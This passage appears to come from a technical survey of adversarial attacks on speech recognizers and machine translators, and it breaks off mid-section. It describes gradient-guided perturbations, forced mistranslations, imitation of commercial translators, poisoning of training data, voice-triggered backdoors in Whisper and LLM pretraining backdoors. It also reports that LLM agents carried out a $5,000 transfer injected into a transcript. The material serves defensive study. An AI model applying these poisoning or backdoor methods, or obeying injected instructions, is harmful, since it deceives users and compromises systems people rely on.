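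Semantic Gambit, an attack by Xie and colleagues, gives the attacker more information about the coming speech by predicting the speaker's next words. It transcribes what the speaker has said so far, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts up to 15 further tokens. Another network then combines the text with the acoustic features to produce a three-second perturbation. After hearing one second of speech, and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the attack raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63%. The researchers' version of Chiquier's network, retrained for the same recognizer, raised it to 12.23%. Both attacks are untargeted, so neither can make the recognizer output a chosen command.

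The 35.63% figure applies only if the perturbation is ready instantly, but calculating it took 0.66 seconds on average, almost all of it for the language model's prediction. When Xie and colleagues left a gap of one second, the error rate was between 11% and 19%, depending on how much speech the attacker had heard. The delay also reduced the advantage of using text. With no delay, the attack averaged 27.9%, against 15.6% for the same network without text. With a one-second delay, the averages were about 17% and 14%. A faster language model might recover some of the loss, but Xie and colleagues have not tested one or played the attack through a loudspeaker.

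Correct predictions by the language model also seem unlikely to explain why the attack works. When Xie and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming speech, the error rate in the strongest setting fell from 35.63% to 23.53%. If correct prediction were the main benefit, the transcript should have raised the error rate. They conclude that text input helps even when the prediction doesn't match what the speaker says.

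The average error rate of 35.63% understates how badly the attack can damage a short sentence. The perturbation lasts only three seconds, but the error rate covers the whole recording, so a long recording contains many undisturbed words. In the strongest setting, the median error rate was 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. Spoken commands are usually short, so the attack could cause an above-average error rate on a voice assistant.

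## Source sentences that force a chosen mistranslation

An attacker who wants to control a translation has to replace, add or remove whole letters or words, and trying every possibility is slow. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, there are about 819,000 ways to replace one token in a 25-token sentence, and about 320 billion ways to replace two. An attacker who knows the translation model's parameters can use a gradient to find the few replacements worth trying.

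### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Let e be the embedding of a token in the source sentence, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and L the attacker's loss, which is small when the translation contains what the attacker wants. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with each number in e. If those rates stayed constant between e and e′, the new loss would be

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L

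The dot product multiplies the corresponding numbers in two vectors and adds the results. Computing the gradient once is enough to estimate the effect of each individual replacement at every position.

Suppose the source contains the word "kind", with embedding (1, 2). The gradient is (3, −1) and the current loss is 5.

| Replacement | e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss | Loss when the attacker runs the model |
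|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nice" | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | −3 | 4.5 |
| "mild" | (1, 4) | (0, 2) | −2 | 3.2 |
| "cold" | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | +4 | not tried |

The estimate ranks "nice" first, but "mild" works better. The rates are accurate only close to e, and the embeddings of other words are usually some distance away. Attackers therefore use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, try the 50 best candidates at each position, keep the replacement with the lowest loss, and repeat until they get the translation they want. For a 25-token sentence, each round takes at most 1,250 runs instead of 819,000. They report that trying at least about ten candidates per position is critical for strong results.

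### Editing letters to remove or change a word

The same estimate works for letters. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1. Changing "a" to "b" moves the 1, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient at "b" minus the gradient at "a". They treat insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring letters in a similar way. On German sentences, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true changes in loss, where 1 would mean that both put the edits in the same order.

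They attacked translation models that take French, German or Czech input letter by letter and output English words. They banned edits that turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, such as "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (nude), because those edits should change the translation.

Removing a chosen word from the translation took an average of 1.9 character edits for French and German and 1.5 for Czech. Random editing took between 5.3 and 7.7 edits. These averages cover only the attempts that removed the word, and they don't account for changes to the rest of the sentence.

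Replacing a word in the translation with a chosen one was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues usually aimed for the word with the second-highest probability at that point in the translation, and required the rest of the translation to stay close to the original. When they aimed for the 100th most likely word instead, they succeeded less than a tenth as often.

In one example, misspelling the German word for "psychotherapist" produced a translation that described a man as a psychopath. But the system had also mistranslated the correctly spelled sentence, describing the man, a violin maker, as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". The misspelling also changed "wizard maker" to "brick maker". The system was trained on only about 210,000 sentence pairs, so the example is weak evidence about a good commercial system.

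An attacker who only wanted to ruin a translation hardly needed the gradient. Deleting one random character from every word reduced the BLEU score for French to 5.9, and deleting characters chosen with the gradient reduced it to 5.0. For German, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen with the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare attacks by whether they achieve a specific goal.

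### Forcing keywords into the translation

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) tried to make chosen keywords appear in the translation, at any position. At each output position, the attack compares the keyword's score with the highest score of any other word. If the keyword's score is lower by 6, 2 and 9 at three positions, the attack works on the second, where the gap is smallest. Two keywords may need the same position, so once one keyword occupies a position, the attack blocks it for the others.

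Seq2Sick adjusts the embeddings of all the source words together, unlike the one-word-at-a-time search, and uses gradient projection to return to real words after each step. When Cheng and colleagues converted to real words only at the end, the attack failed on all 100 sentences in a text summarization test, because the nearest real words were too far from the solution. To keep most of the sentence intact, they add a penalty equal to the sum of the distances that the words move, which favours moving a few words a long way and leaving the rest unchanged.

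They tested the attack on 500 short English sentences, averaging 11.5 words, and a translator into German:

| Keywords required | Success rate | Source words changed | BLEU between original and altered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

Forcing three keywords into the translation required changing nearly half of the source sentence. The translator was also an older, recurrent model, and the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against a transformer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models that write text are harder to attack than image classifiers, because the changes to the source are visible and some outputs seem impossible to force.

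Sadrizadeh and colleagues later got better results than Seq2Sick on transformers. Their attack uses embeddings from a language model to measure how similar source words are, and these capture meaning better than the translator's own embeddings. It also reconsiders at every step which output position is easiest to attack. It put "guerre" (war) into 99.3% of French translations and "Krieg" into 83.8% of German ones, compared with 86.7% and 27.4% for Seq2Sick. It took about 8 seconds per sentence, while Seq2Sick took 38. Unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues, they did not require the rest of the translation to stay the same, which may partly explain why unlikely words were no harder for them to insert.

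A success by this measure isn't always a mistranslation. In their published example, the keyword is "programme" and the source sentence mentions a "rescue package". Seq2Sick replaced "package" with "Programs", so "programmes" was a correct translation. Sadrizadeh's attack made a subtler edit, changing "bureaucracy" to a clipped form of "workforce". The French for "rescue package" then became "programme de sauvetage", which is a reasonable translation.

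### Copying commercial translators to attack them

All of these attacks are white-box, so Wallace and colleagues trained copies of commercial translators from Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations, which came without probabilities, and trained a transformer on the pairs.

On a standard test of news translation, the copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals:

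| Service | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 |

For Nepali to English, where they imitated only Google, the scores were 22.1 and 22.0. The copies also stayed within 0.9 BLEU of the originals on TED talks, a different kind of text. In a separate experiment with their own translators, imitation still worked when the copy had a different architecture and learned from different sentences, although it needed more data.

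Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker could collect the German translations for as little as $10, not counting training, by scraping the free demonstration page with the cheapest rented computers. At the official prices of the time, translating the same text would have cost about $12,800 with Google or $6,000 with Bing.

Because the researchers had full access to the copies, they could use the gradient search to create sentences and then send them to the real services. They built four attacks. One of them, the targeted flip, changes one chosen word of the translation into another. In the published example, the source reads "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" When the researchers changed 100 to 102, Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, or about 72°F.

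A malicious nonsense attack starts with a threatening or vulgar sentence and replaces its tokens one at a time, keeping only replacements that leave the translation unchanged. The result looks like gibberish in English but still translates into something offensive. Google translated one such string as a German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country".

They tested these two attacks on 200 sentences. For the flips, they picked a German word with an antonym and tried to make the translation use its antonym instead. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the copy that also worked on the real service.

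| Service | Flips that worked on the copy | Flips that transferred | Nonsense that worked on the copy | Nonsense that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a flip would work from start to finish, which was about 19% for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. That could be enough for an attacker with many sentences to choose from, who can quickly query the system to see which ones work. The flips changed between 10% and 13% of the source tokens.

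Training the copy on Google's own output helped more attacks transfer. When the researchers built attacks on a translator trained on human translations instead, only 8.8% transferred to Google, about half the rate for the copy.

Each of the other two attacks uses one fixed phrase for any sentence, like a universal perturbation in audio. To find each phrase, the researchers averaged the gradient over many sentences. One phrase, added to the end of a sentence, made Systran's translation almost unrelated to the original translation, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding random tokens instead gave scores of about 60. The other phrase made Bing's German translation leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it. This worked for 76 of 100 combinations of a harmless opening and a secret-sounding ending such as "the revolution begins at 6pm".

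The attacks worked in April 2020. Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies and supplied a proposed defence.

### Giving imitators misleading translations

One defence makes a translator harder to copy. A sentence usually has several good translations, and some are worse training material for an imitator than others. For each request, the service generates 100 alternatives and discards those that differ too much from its normal output. For each one left, it calculates the gradient an imitator would follow when training on it. It returns the alternative whose gradient points furthest away from that of the normal translation. The service doesn't know the imitator's parameters, so it calculates the gradients using ten saved versions of a model of its own.

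In one setting, the defence lowered the imitator's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8, so honest users get slightly worse translations. The service also has to generate and evaluate 100 candidates for each sentence.

The defence reduced the transfer rate of malicious nonsense from 38% to between 32.5% and 27%, depending on how far the alternatives could differ from the normal output. It probably couldn't reduce the rate to zero, since 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. If 11.5% is the lowest achievable rate, the defence removed between a fifth and two fifths of the extra transfer due to imitation. Wallace and colleagues tested it only on a small translator of their own, against an imitator with the same architecture and the same source sentences.

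### When a changed translation is an error

If an attacker changes the meaning of the source, a good translator should change the translation. Many apparent successes involve such a change in meaning. In one example from Seq2Sick, the target keywords are "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), and the altered English sentence contains the word "dog". As evidence that its changes preserved meaning, Seq2Sick reports that a sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of altered sentences from its summarization test. This evidence is weak, because two equally negative sentences can describe different events.

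Wu and colleagues used an English–Chinese dictionary to measure the problem. They counted an insertion as invalid if the attack had added a translation of the keyword to the source, and a removal as invalid if it had deleted the corresponding source word. By the usual standard, Seq2Sick succeeded on 59% of sentences, but 44% of those successes were invalid, which leaves about 33%. The method behind Wallace's targeted flips succeeded on 46%, but 68% of those successes were invalid, which leaves about 15%. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random made the chosen word disappear in 54% of cases, more often than the flip method did.

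The correction for flips doesn't apply directly to the commercial services. Wu and colleagues checked only whether a word had disappeared, whereas Wallace and colleagues needed its antonym to appear and had banned the antonym's translations from the source. Deleting the word for "hot" easily removes "heiß" from the German, but it doesn't make "kalt" a correct translation. The temperature example is also an error by any standard, since changing 100°F to 102°F doesn't justify 22°C.

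*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more general criterion, that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source but destroy the meaning of the translation. The paper adds the similarity between the original and altered source to the share of the translation's quality that the attack destroys, both measured from 0 to 1. A total above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than the source.

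For example, if the quality score falls from 60 to 45, the loss is 0.25. With a source similarity of 0.88, the total is 1.13, and the attack counts as a success. With a similarity of 0.70, the total is 0.95, and the attack fails because it damaged the source more than the translation.

Michel and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a replacement. They measured similarity and quality with chrF, a score based on shared character sequences, which agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. The averages below are for a French-to-English transformer, and the last column is their sum.

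| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Translation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

Unrestricted word substitutions damaged the translation most, but on average they damaged the source slightly more. Only misspellings passed the test of damaging the translation more than the source. This is partly because the measure compares characters, and a misspelled word keeps most of them. Inserting "not" also leaves most characters in place, but it reverses the meaning. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions later work that extended the idea with character substitutions that readers can't see.

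For keyword attacks, Michel and colleagues suggested checking whether the source contains a translation of the keyword. Wu and colleagues ran this check five years later and also proposed a stricter test, in which the attacker picks a source word and changes only the words around it. The attack succeeds if the altered sentence is still fluent and meaningful but the output no longer contains any dictionary translation of the chosen word.

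Wu and colleagues' own white-box attack passed the automatic part of this test in 73% of cases on a transformer, and in 58% on a much larger collection of sentences. But when people rated 100 of the altered sentences, they judged only 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Wu and colleagues treat the 94% that were not meaningless as reassuring, but that is a lower standard than they had set. The test also covers only removals, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could insert a chosen word under comparable rules.

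Another option is a round-trip test, which doesn't need a reference translation. The researcher translates the altered sentence into the other language and back, then compares the result with the altered sentence. If the meaning survives, the translator probably handled the edit correctly. If the meaning changes, the error may have occurred in either direction, so this result alone doesn't prove that the attack worked.

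These criteria test whether the translator made a mistake, which may not matter to an attacker. People who read a translation often can't read the original, so they won't notice if it is misspelled or garbled. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that police wrongly arrested a man in 2017 after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The error occurred without an attack, because the translator confused two words that differ by one character.

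An attacker who controls the whole source text could usually just write the harmful sentence. Altering an innocent one makes sense mainly when a moderator or someone else who knows the source language will also see it, or when a filter checks it before translation. Malicious nonsense could get past a filter that looks for threats in English, though Wallace and colleagues point out that a language model could flag the ungrammatical text. An attacker who can poison the training data does not need to alter the source sentence so visibly.

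### Tests on Google, Alibaba and Baidu

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked three commercial translators with far fewer queries than it takes to copy one. They adapted the method from one they had designed for text classifiers. It collects the translator's outputs for 50 texts, sorts the texts and outputs into three groups by meaning, and trains a small classifier to predict the group. To attack a sentence, it replaces words with synonyms that push the classifier towards the group furthest from the sentence's meaning. The attacker then sends the best candidate, or the best five, to the translator.

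With five candidates per sentence, the translations lost the following share of their BLEU scores:

| Service | English to French | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Baidu | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A loss of 0.47 would reduce a score of 40 to about 21. An older attack caused a larger loss on Baidu's Chinese translations, 0.68, but it needed about 46 queries per sentence and altered the source much more. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its altered sentences scored 0.67, compared with 0.87 for those of Wang and colleagues.

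These losses probably overstate the number of real errors. If an attacker replaces a source word with a synonym and the translator correctly picks a different French word, the BLEU score falls. The embedding-based similarity of 0.87 doesn't show how much the substitutions changed the meaning, and it isn't comparable with the chrF scores that Michel and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues also measured only damage to the translations and did not try to make any of the three services produce a chosen word, so their results don't update the transfer rates from 2020. The tests may be older than the paper, since its references for Baidu and Alibaba give an access date of October 2023. It is therefore unclear how often a targeted flip would work on a commercial translator in 2026, particularly one that now uses a general language model. Such a model might cope better with odd spellings, but it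 might also follow instructions hidden in the source text.

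## Mistranslations and triggers planted in training data

An attacker can poison a translation system's training data with a false translation of a phrase. The system learns it and then mistranslates that phrase in ordinary sentences that users type. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, only a way to get text into the data that developers collect from the web.

### False sentence pairs on web pages

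Machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations. Developers collect many of these pairs automatically from websites that publish the same page in two languages. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) took real German–English pairs and falsified one phrase on the English side, leaving the rest a good translation. In one attack, they paired the German for "help refugees" with "stop refugees", and in another, the German for "immigrants" with "illegal immigrants".

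To test whether such pairs would pass the usual filters, the researchers added them to saved copies of 48 bilingual news articles from the UN Refugee Agency. They then ran Bitextor, the program used to build ParaCrawl, a very large public collection of sentence pairs. With a strict quality filter, 35.2% of the false pairs got through, compared with 42.3% of correct pairs placed in the same articles. For sentences of 20 to 30 words, the figures were 47.9% and 55.5%. The filter rejected correct pairs nearly as often as false ones, so the false phrase had little effect on whether a pair was rejected.

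This test starts from pages that a crawler has already saved. Xu and colleagues did not publish any pages. They consider it realistic that a crawler would collect such pages, because the archives that developers use often include blogs, which anyone can write.

### Competition from correct pairs

The researchers first poisoned a small translation model that had about 197,000 training pairs, none of which contained the German for "help refugees". They added 16 false pairs, or 0.008% of the data, which were the model's only examples of the phrase. The model then translated it as "stop refugees" in more than 60% of the test sentences.

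Correct pairs containing the same phrase make the attack harder. When the researchers added 16 correct pairs for "immigrants", they needed about twice as many false pairs to reach a success rate of around 80%. The number of pairs matters as well as the ratio of false to correct ones, since an attack with 1,024 of each succeeded more often than one with 16 of each.

They then retrained the winning German-to-English system from a 2019 translation competition. Its 29.6 million training pairs included 6,356 with a correct translation of "immigrant".

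| False pairs | Share of training data | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The smallest number of planted sentence pairs that worked more than half the time was 2,048, or about one in every 14,500 training pairs. If 35% of published pairs pass the filter, an attacker would have to publish about 5,800, and a crawler would have to find them all. One page can hold many pairs, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 4,096 might take dozens of pages.

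At 2,048, correct pairs still outnumbered false ones three to one. The test may favour the attacker somewhat, because the researchers drew the poisoned and test sentences from the same collections of text.

The attack hardly changes BLEU scores, so a general quality check wouldn't reveal it. In the small translator, the scores for sentences about immigrants actually rose as the researchers added poison, because the false pairs are otherwise good training examples for that topic. Better translators were also easier to poison. Of three network designs, the transformer had the highest BLEU score and was the most vulnerable.

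### Poison before and during fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a translator that someone else has trained, which means they continue training it on data for their own purpose. Xu and colleagues found that poison from the original training mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning data was clean, with the attack's success rate never above 3%.

That figure is an average over 13 budgets, from 2 to 8,192 false pairs, so the attack could have succeeded much more than 3% of the time at the largest budgets. The fine-tuning data was also nearly twice as large as the original training data, at 361,000 pairs against 197,000. Developers usually fine-tune on much less data than the original training used, which might leave more of the poison intact.

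With 32 false pairs among the roughly 197,000 used for fine-tuning, the competition-winning system mistranslated the phrase in nearly 80% of test sentences. Adding correct pairs to the original training data gave little protection.

The experiments support two defences, fine-tuning on trusted data and including plenty of correct pairs for phrases an attacker might choose. Xu and colleagues also suggest better filters for small mismatches between the two sentences in a pair, and a search for rare or insulting words near well-known names, but they tested neither.

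### Poisoning text in a single language

Developers also train translators on text that has no translation, using a method called back-translation. To improve a German-to-English translator, they collect English sentences, have an English-to-German translator produce German versions, and add the pairs to the training data. The machine-made German may contain errors, but people wrote the English, so the translator still learns to produce fluent English.

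An attacker then only has to publish English sentences. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to make a German-to-English translator add an insult to a name, so that a German sentence about Albert Einstein would come out as one about "dopey Albert Einstein". In their injection attack, they inserted "dopey" before the name in ordinary English sentences. But the English-to-German translator usually translates the insult too, so the sentence pair is correct and doesn't directly teach the German-to-English translator to add the word.

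Their smuggling attack relies on translators sometimes leaving words out. The researchers ran each poisoned sentence through an English-to-German translator and kept it only if the insult disappeared. The resulting pair has "Albert Einstein" in German and "dopey Albert Einstein" in English. Such omissions are common in some contexts. When the researchers put "reprobate" before Einstein's name in one sentence and had two commercial services translate it into three languages, only one of the six translations included the word. For other phrases, only 2% or 3% of sentences passed the test, so they used a language model to write more sentences around the phrases that worked.

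They tested both attacks on a translator with about 200,000 sentence pairs and 200,000 additional English sentences. They poisoned 1,024 sentences for each phrase and counted how often the unwanted word appeared in the translation.

| Phrase | Injection | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman Van Gogh" | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 55.6% | 53.5% |
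| "flat earth" | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Smuggling had no real advantage for the first three phrases, and injection did clearly better for Einstein. One likely reason is that 1,024 poisoned sentences is a lot for such a small dataset. "Flat" and "earth" are common words, so the translator had many correct examples of both, and only smuggling overcame them to any extent.

The advantage of smuggling was much clearer with 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences. Injecting 1,024 sentences for "dopey Albert Einstein" succeeded only 0.7% of the time, whereas smuggling had a noticeable effect with 256. Wang and colleagues describe 1,024 sentences as 0.02% of the training set, but that is their share of the 5 million English sentences alone, and they make up about 0.01% of all 10 million pairs after back-translation. The attacker doesn't need the developer's own English-to-German translator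 to select the sentences, since Google Translate worked nearly as well.

As a defence, the researchers repeated the trusted sentence pairs more often during training to reduce the influence of the poisoned text. This reduced the success rate in the small translator but also lowered its translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points. In the large translator, smuggling still succeeded 43% of the time when they repeated the trusted pairs eight times. They suspect that languages with little text on the web are at greater risk because developers have to use whatever text they can find, but they only simulated this with a small amount of German.

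### A person's voice as the trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In the translation attacks, the trigger is the chosen phrase, which anyone might type. Earlier backdoors in speech systems usually responded to a sound that the attacker had to add. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used an ultrasonic signal in *Can You Hear It?*. They report 100% success after poisoning less than 1% of the training data, but the attacker had to play the signal near the victim's device.

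In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London described a backdoor that a particular person sets off just by talking in their ordinary voice. The backdoored recognizers transcribed almost anything the target said as "I am hacked" while still transcribing other people's speech. The attacker doesn't have to play any audio or be near the target.

This attacker needs much more access during training than someone who publishes false translations. They have to fine-tune the model themselves before the victim gets it, rather than just put recordings on the web. An employee or a company that distributes modified models could do this.

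The attack is possible because a recognizer keeps information about who is speaking, even though a transcript doesn't need it. Krčo and colleagues could tell the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy using a simple classifier on Whisper's internal representation of the sound. They first fine-tuned the model to identify speakers as well as transcribe them, which made the differences between voices more prominent in that representation. They then fine-tuned it on the target's recordings with false transcripts and on other people's recordings with normal ones. They used only two minutes of real speech from the target and produced another 18 minutes with a voice-cloning program.

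The main target was the actor Judi Dench. On 190 real recordings from sessions not used in training, the medium version of Whisper produced the false transcript 90.2% of the time, and NVIDIA's recognizer Parakeet 97.0% of the time. Without the cloned speech, Whisper's rate was 72.6%. For four other actors, it was 50% to 68%, so the figure for Dench is not typical.

Other speakers rarely set off the backdoor. In a test with 80 recordings, the false transcript appeared for 1.7% of their recordings with Whisper and for none with Parakeet. People who sound like the target are more likely to trigger it. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10.9% of recordings from the 16 most similar voices set off the backdoor in Whisper.

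The attack also made Whisper worse at transcribing people in general, as the word error rates on three standard test sets show:

| Test set | Whisper before | Whisper after | Parakeet before | Parakeet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| FLEURS | 6.7% | 13.2% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| VoxPopuli | 12.5% | 16.2% | 13.1% | 14.7% |

Whisper's error rate on FLEURS nearly doubled, so a developer who compared the model with the original would probably notice. The small changes to Parakeet would be easier to miss.

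Krčo and colleagues also tried false transcripts that depend on what the target says. They trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing "not", and it did so correctly in 35.0% of suitable recordings. Without the speaker-identification phase, the rate fell to 12.6%. That phase made no clear difference to the success of the fixed-phrase attack, an easier task because the output is always the same.

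In the most dangerous version, the recognizer transcribed Dench normally but added an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper inserted it in 93.2% of her recordings. The researchers passed these transcripts, without the audio, to GPT-4o and three Claude models, which could make payments in a simulated bank. Depending on the model, they carried out the transfer for 48% to 82% of the transcripts that contained the instruction. (The paper's abstract gives different figures, 96.9% and "up to 87.5%", which don't match its detailed results.)

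Fine-tuning Whisper on clean speech almost removed the backdoor, reducing its success rate to at most 2.3% for the two actors tested, and worked even without recordings of the target. Fine-tuning was less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni, a large audio-language model, where one set of clean recordings reduced the average rate only from about 46% to 32%. Software that disguises the speaker's voice before transcription also weakened the attack, but not when the attacker had included disguised recordings in the training data.

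### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, a larger model with more data would be harder to poison.

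For the largest model, 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number may be higher for more complicated behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result concerns gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model that operates a computer run a harmful command when it encountered certain file paths. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as 250 of Souly's documents. After further training on clean data, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. This measure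 favours the attacker, because a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure if every prompt had the same chance. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%.

Getting 250 documents into the training data takes far more than 250 attempts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the saved web pages they examined. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the later filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting but far from easy.

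Results differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that attack success increased with model size. Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models prefer one company to another, found that larger models kept less of the effect. The two groups tested different behaviours, so both results may be correct.

None of these experiments tests translation. In the closest one, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, but the model only had to continue the text in German, not translate it. Graf and colleagues studied filters that keep only English pages, so their estimate doesn't apply to pages in other languages.

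250 documents may also be too few to change the translation of a common phrase, because Souly's triggers had little or no competition from clean text. In Xu's experiments, 16 false pairs were enough for a phrase with no correct pairs, but it took 2,048 to reach 53% against 6,356 correct ones. The second translator also had 150 times as much training data, and Xu and colleagues did not test a phrase without correct pairs at that scale, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the competition and how much from the amount of data. An attacker might need far fewer examples for a new product or a little-known politician, whose name hardly appears in the training data.

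## Attacks on speech models that both transcribe and translate

OpenAI's Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary and Meta's Seamless each use one network to transcribe and translate speech. An attacker who controls only the audio can sometimes change whether the model transcribes or translates, as well as which words it produces.

### Special tokens

Whisper's decoder starts every output from a few special tokens that don't correspond to spoken words. One marks the start, one gives the language of the speech, and one sets the task, either transcription or translation into English. The decoder then produces text until it generates an end token. The task token affects the probability of everything after it. The model learns in training to follow this token, but nothing in the design forces it to, so audio crafted for the purpose can override the chosen task.

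Canary also takes a task token. Seamless doesn't need the source language as an input, because it maps speech in any language to a shared internal representation of meaning. It can also produce spoken translations, using features from the step that generates the text, so an attacker who wants a false spoken translation can target the text.

### Ordinary noise and adversarial noise

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of varied recordings and handles ordinary noise well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this robustness extends to adversarial attacks. They compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain model of similar design that was trained only on LibriSpeech audiobooks. They tested the models with white noise that had as much energy as the speech (0 dB), and with adversarial perturbations calculated from the models' gradients, at signal-to-noise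 ratios of 40 and 35 dB. The table gives word error rates on 75 recordings for the SpeechBrain model and four multilingual versions of Whisper.

| Model | No noise | White noise, 0 dB | Adversarial, 40 dB | Adversarial, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
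| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper small, the version closest in size to the SpeechBrain model, made far fewer errors than that model in white noise but almost exactly as many under the 35 dB attack. Larger versions of Whisper did better under attack, but even for Whisper large, a perturbation at 40 dB caused slightly more errors than white noise with 10,000 times its energy.

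Olivier and Raj also made Whisper transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The first token was especially hard to change, so they gave it double weight in the loss. The attack succeeded on 9 to 17 of the 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper, and on 14 for Whisper large. The larger multilingual versions needed louder perturbations, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB for Whisper large. (Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes above 30 dB, which is impossible with that average.) Pizarro and colleagues' later attacks on Whisper succeeded more consistently.

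Attackers can also target the language detection in Whisper, a multilingual model that has to identify the language if the user doesn't specify it. Olivier and Raj made Whisper medium detect the wrong language with perturbations at 45 dB. The output was often a nonsensical mixture of the two languages. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%. They also trained a universal perturbation on 70 sentences to make Whisper identify any speech as Serbian, which raised error rates by 20 to 40 percentage points.

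### A short sound that mutes Whisper

The end token gives an attacker a simple way to stop a transcription. If Whisper produces it first, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound a that has this effect when someone plays it before any speech. They used gradients to maximise

Σⱼ log p(first token = end token | a followed by recording j)

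over a set of LibriSpeech recordings. Because the same a has to work for every recording in the sum, it is likely to work on speech the attacker has never heard.

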